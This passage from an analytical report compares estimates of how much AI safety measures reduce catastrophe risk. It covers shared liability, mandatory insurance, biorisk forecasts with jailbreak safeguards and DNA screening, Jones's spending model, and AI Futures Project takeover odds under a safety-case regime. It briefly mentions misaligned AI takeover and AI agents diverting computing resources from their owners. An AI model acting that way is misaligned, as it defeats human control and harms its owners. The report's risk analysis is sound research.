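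Suppose D causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt. The others owe the remaining $90 billion. If they divide it in proportion to their catastrophe risks, A and B pay $22.5 billion each and C pays $45 billion. Suppose D could lower its yearly chance of such an accident from 6 to 5 percent. D's expected losses would fall by only $100 million a year, but the combined expected losses of A, B and C would fall by $900 million. They would have good reason to inspect D, share their techniques or even pay for its safeguards. Without the law, the victims would bear that $900 million, and no company would have a financial reason to prevent it.

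The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman would prefer that the other companies pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it can. That company would then lose as much as it does under present law and would have no new reason to be careless. But he is unsure that bankruptcy is always desirable, since a failed company's staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous one. If the other companies have to pay earlier, he suggests treating their payments as loans.

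Measuring riskiness could be harder. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size. Under this formula, D, the smallest and most dangerous of the four companies, would probably owe the least if another company caused a catastrophe, and it couldn't reduce its share by installing better safeguards.

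US nuclear operators already work under a similar arrangement. Since 1975, the law has made them share the cost of a major accident at any plant once the owner's insurance runs out. Insurers now cover about the first $500 million and the operators together about the next $13 billion. Trout observes that this arrangement didn't lead operators to police each other. They began only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they had seen a disaster and started to pay premiums in advance. Four years is a short time to judge by, but it suggests that a bill operators may never have to pay gives them only a weak incentive to police each other.

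Trout would instead require the leading AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against catastrophes and forbid them to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He hopes this would push them to form a mutual insurer, to which each company would pay a yearly premium that it could lower by becoming safer. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover. Those he spoke to suggested that even a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 percent of the insured sum.

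Both proposals become ineffective when the damage is large enough. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Once a disaster has bankrupted every AI company, further damage costs them nothing, so shared liability works best for accidents that would bankrupt one company but whose costs the others could still pay.

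## Expert estimates of the industry-wide effect

Some researchers ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is with and without safety measures, instead of using aggregation rules. Experts can allow for things that no formula includes, such as how governments might react, but outsiders can't check each step of their reasoning. Most of these estimates assume that the whole industry adopts the measures at once, which has happened with few real techniques.

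### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, then repeated the forecast under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

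| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points, or about 89 percent of the added risk. This cuts the total yearly risk, which is 1.25 percent without the safeguards, by 68 percent. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year, and larger epidemics would raise that number.

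AI companies could deliver only part of this reduction. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included protection against jailbreaks, a requirement that the weights of leading models stay closed, and laws in major economies requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4 percent figure therefore depends on complete coverage, the absence of leading open-weight models, and screening by a second industry.

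If D in the four-company example stayed out, the filters would again have a weakest-link problem, but screening DNA orders would still work because it doesn't depend on which model an attacker used. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the 0.85 points would remain without D.

Most of the experts expected that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already had. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5 percent for 2028 before any new safeguards. But people don't always revise their views as much as they predict. In a later survey by the same institute, the median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3 percent, even though the question covered slightly more events, including outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

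That later survey accompanied a randomised trial, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them.

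| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

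In one study AI passed a difficult test sooner than experts expected, and in the other it helped beginners with laboratory work less than they expected. Neither error shows directly whether the experts' estimate of the safeguards is too high or too low. But a filter can't prevent much harm if the answers it blocks wouldn't have helped anyone, so the benefit of safeguards depends on how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work, which is uncertain.

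The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which filters on AI models would do little to prevent.

The size of the epidemic matters too. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgment to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also significantly helped with planning attacks, the yearly risk might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The paper equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. A forecast of only whether deaths will exceed 100,000 doesn't distinguish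 such an epidemic from one 20 times smaller.

### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the cost instead. His model treats society as one decision-maker that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of human extinction from AI. The best division satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

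Here $s$ is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, $\delta$ is the risk that remains, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $v$ is about 180. With $\eta$ at 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

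Nobody has measured $\eta$, so Jones assumes a curve for how risk responds to spending. If society spends the share $s$ every year for $T$ years, the remaining risk is

$$\delta = \delta_0\left[1 - \varphi + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right],$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending and $\varphi$ is the part of it that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, $\xi$, is the fraction of that removable part that one full year of GDP would eliminate.

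In Jones's baseline, the risk starts at 1 percent, half of it is removable, spending a year's worth of GDP eliminates half of the removable part, and society has ten years to act. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which eliminates two thirds of the removable part and lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP | Remaining risk |
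|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

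The recommended share is highest when safety spending is moderately effective, because ineffective spending reduces risk too little to justify a large budget, and very effective spending reduces it enough with a smaller one. If the starting risk were only 0.1 percent, the recommended share in the model would be zero.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent in the other two thirds. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which is over 400 times the earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's annual spending on safety computing.

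However, the shares in the March 2025 version of the paper look too high on Jones's own figures. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of that a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of spending toward the reduction in risk but only one year toward the cost.

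By the same arithmetic, spending 1 percent of GDP for one year costs $850 per person and buys a risk reduction worth about $350. Under the baseline assumptions, even modest spending therefore wouldn't pay for itself unless society also valued future generations. It would pay for itself at a starting risk of 4 percent, and Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His broader conclusion that society spends too little may well be right, but the case for it depends on a higher risk, more effective spending or some concern for future people.

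The effectiveness assumption is also quite pessimistic about early spending. In the baseline, $310 billion eliminates only 0.7 percent of the removable risk. Early spending might achieve far more if careless companies could adopt cheap, proven safeguards first, but Jones's curve doesn't allow for this.

The model also contains no companies. It adds up all spending, so a dollar spent at company A reduces risk as much as a dollar spent at company D, and it leaves out the possibility that rivals speed up in response. Jones acknowledges that AI companies create large negative externalities and that the market would probably not reach the best outcome without intervention.

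In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate what a society would pay every year, forever, to remove the whole risk. They find that it would give up at least 10 percent of consumption even if the risk were only about 1 percent, near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. This is the most that a perfect solution would be worth. Because they don't address effectiveness, their result doesn't show what to pay for a technique that removes a tenth of the risk.

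### The AI Futures Project's example

The highest estimates come from the AI Futures Project. Gan's race model took its three companies, 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the project's worked example. The example also includes a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps that risk. The project judges that this regime would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent.

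The regime cuts cumulative hazard by 63 percent, but the starting risk is so high that few people would accept what remains. Gan applies the same proportional cut to a starting risk of 25 percent and gets a remaining risk of 10 percent.

Gan's results don't independently support the project's numbers, because Gan's model uses those numbers as inputs. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk to 40 percent, but that was the project's figure for the risk with audits and a cap, not a pause. The choice of target matters a good deal, because with a target of 50 percent, no setting of the contest between companies would have produced the 50 percent research share that the model starts from.

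Other forecasts of the danger depend on the question asked. Gan cites an estimate by Greenblatt that also puts the danger at 75 percent if a rapid takeoff happens with almost no safety effort. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group of experienced forecasters, gives a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Samotsvety's figure isn't conditional on a rapid takeoff, so it should be lower even if the group agreed with Greenblatt about everything else.

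The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo has also estimated the risk under a more ambitious plan, in which countries regulate their own AI companies and verify each other's compliance. Rodriguez and Cox report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even then, and that the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. If the alternative were the 75 percent case, the overall risk would be between 63 and 72 percent. The plan would remove most of the danger if adopted, but it lowers the expected risk by only 3 to 12 points because governments probably won't adopt it.

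### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds and can change their answers after seeing each other's anonymous reasoning. The experts judged the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

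The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no new measures to their existing practices. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent, but only five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

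Without new measures, competition between developers tied for the highest average severity among the 24 risks, and the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. With mitigations, they put the chance between 5 and 10 percent, a reduction of about 40 to 70 percent. This is more optimistic than Gan's model, in which audits and extra safety research do little to slow a race. The experts may have been thinking of measures that limit the speed of development, or they may have given less thought to how rivals would respond.

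The 24 risk categories overlap, so combining their probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could make either more likely. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5 percent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 71 percent, even with the mitigations.

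Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10 percent line. The financial threshold for a "catastrophe" is also low. Friedman's figure for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States is 160 times as high.

These surveys rate packages of measures, so they offer little guidance to a company deciding which technique to fund. No expert survey appears to compare individual techniques, such as monitoring agents or training models against deception, by how much each would lower risk across the industry.

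### Asking language models

Pinter, whose market model appeared earlier, had no data on how much computing capacity AI agents divert from their owners' work, so he asked four leading language models for plausible values and used their answers in the model. The 12 central assessments imply a 0.10 to 1.33 percent chance of a common loss, and the shared risk adds little to diversion. But two of the 36 scenarios imply chances of about 68 and 83 percent.

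These assessments are much weaker evidence than the human forecasts. The language models have no record of predicting such losses, and they supplied inputs to a simplified economy, not forecasts of real events. The 12 assessments also aren't independent, since they came from four models, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies tend to share errors. The agreement among the central assessments may reflect similar training data.

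The two extreme scenarios are more useful as a test of the economic model. They show that inputs that are possible according to a language model can take the same economy from a small risk to a probable disaster. They don't imply a one-in-18 chance of disaster, because the scenarios are not random draws from possible futures. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and says measuring the risk would require a careful statistical design.

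### Why the estimates have no meaningful average

| Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Assumed coverage | Assumed effectiveness | Do companies react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: 1.25% falls to 0.4% | Epidemic that kills over 100,000 | The year 2028 | All leading models, plus DNA orders in major economies | Each forecaster's judgment | Left to each forecaster |
| Jones: 1% falls to 0.67% | Human extinction | One event after ten years | Total spending, with no separate companies | A year of GDP eliminates half of the removable part | No |
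| AI Futures Project: 75% falls to about 40% | Loss of control or a similar catastrophe | An 18-month takeoff at full speed | All three leading companies | The project's judgment | A government cap limits each company's risk |
| Saeri and colleagues: 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more, falling to 5 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Five years | Society as a whole | Each expert's judgment | Left to each expert |
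| Pinter: 0.10–1.33% in central assessments | Loss of part of everyone's income | One period of the model | No added safeguards | None | Firms and AI agents respond to wages |

In the first three estimates, the risk remaining after safety measures is 0.4, 0.67 and 40 percent. Their average of about 14 percent is meaningless because the estimates cover different periods (one year or ten) and different outcomes (an epidemic or extinction). Converting them to the same period helps only a little. A yearly risk of 0.4 percent becomes 3.9 percent over ten years if it stays constant, which is unlikely while AI is improving quickly.

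The AI Futures Project's figures also apply only if a rapid takeoff happens. Someone who gives such a takeoff a one-in-five chance would reduce the 75 percent figure to 15 percent. The biological forecasts instead assume that AI can already help half of non-experts make a virus. Averaging the two sets of figures would combine estimates that depend on different events, and nobody knows how likely those events are to occur together.

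Comparing proportional reductions leaves out what each measure requires, although it looks more promising. The reductions would lower the four-company example's 9.7 percent catastrophe risk to 3.2 percent using the biological forecasts, 6.6 percent using Jones's baseline and 3.7 percent using the AI Futures Project's regime. The first requires closed weights and DNA screening, the second requires spending a sixth of GDP, and the third requires a government that can cap every company's risk. The average of 4.5 percent doesn't correspond to any of these policies. Jones also assumed the effectiveness behind his figure, so averaging it with the others would give an assumption the same weight as a forecast.

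The table also has no estimates for partial coverage, such as how far risk would fall if A adopted a safeguard and B, C and D did not. That is the choice a single company faces. Researchers could ask forecasters the same question three times, supposing the safeguard was in place at one company, at companies with half of all use, and at every company. If the estimates barely changed until coverage was complete, the forecasters would in effect be applying the weakest-link rule.
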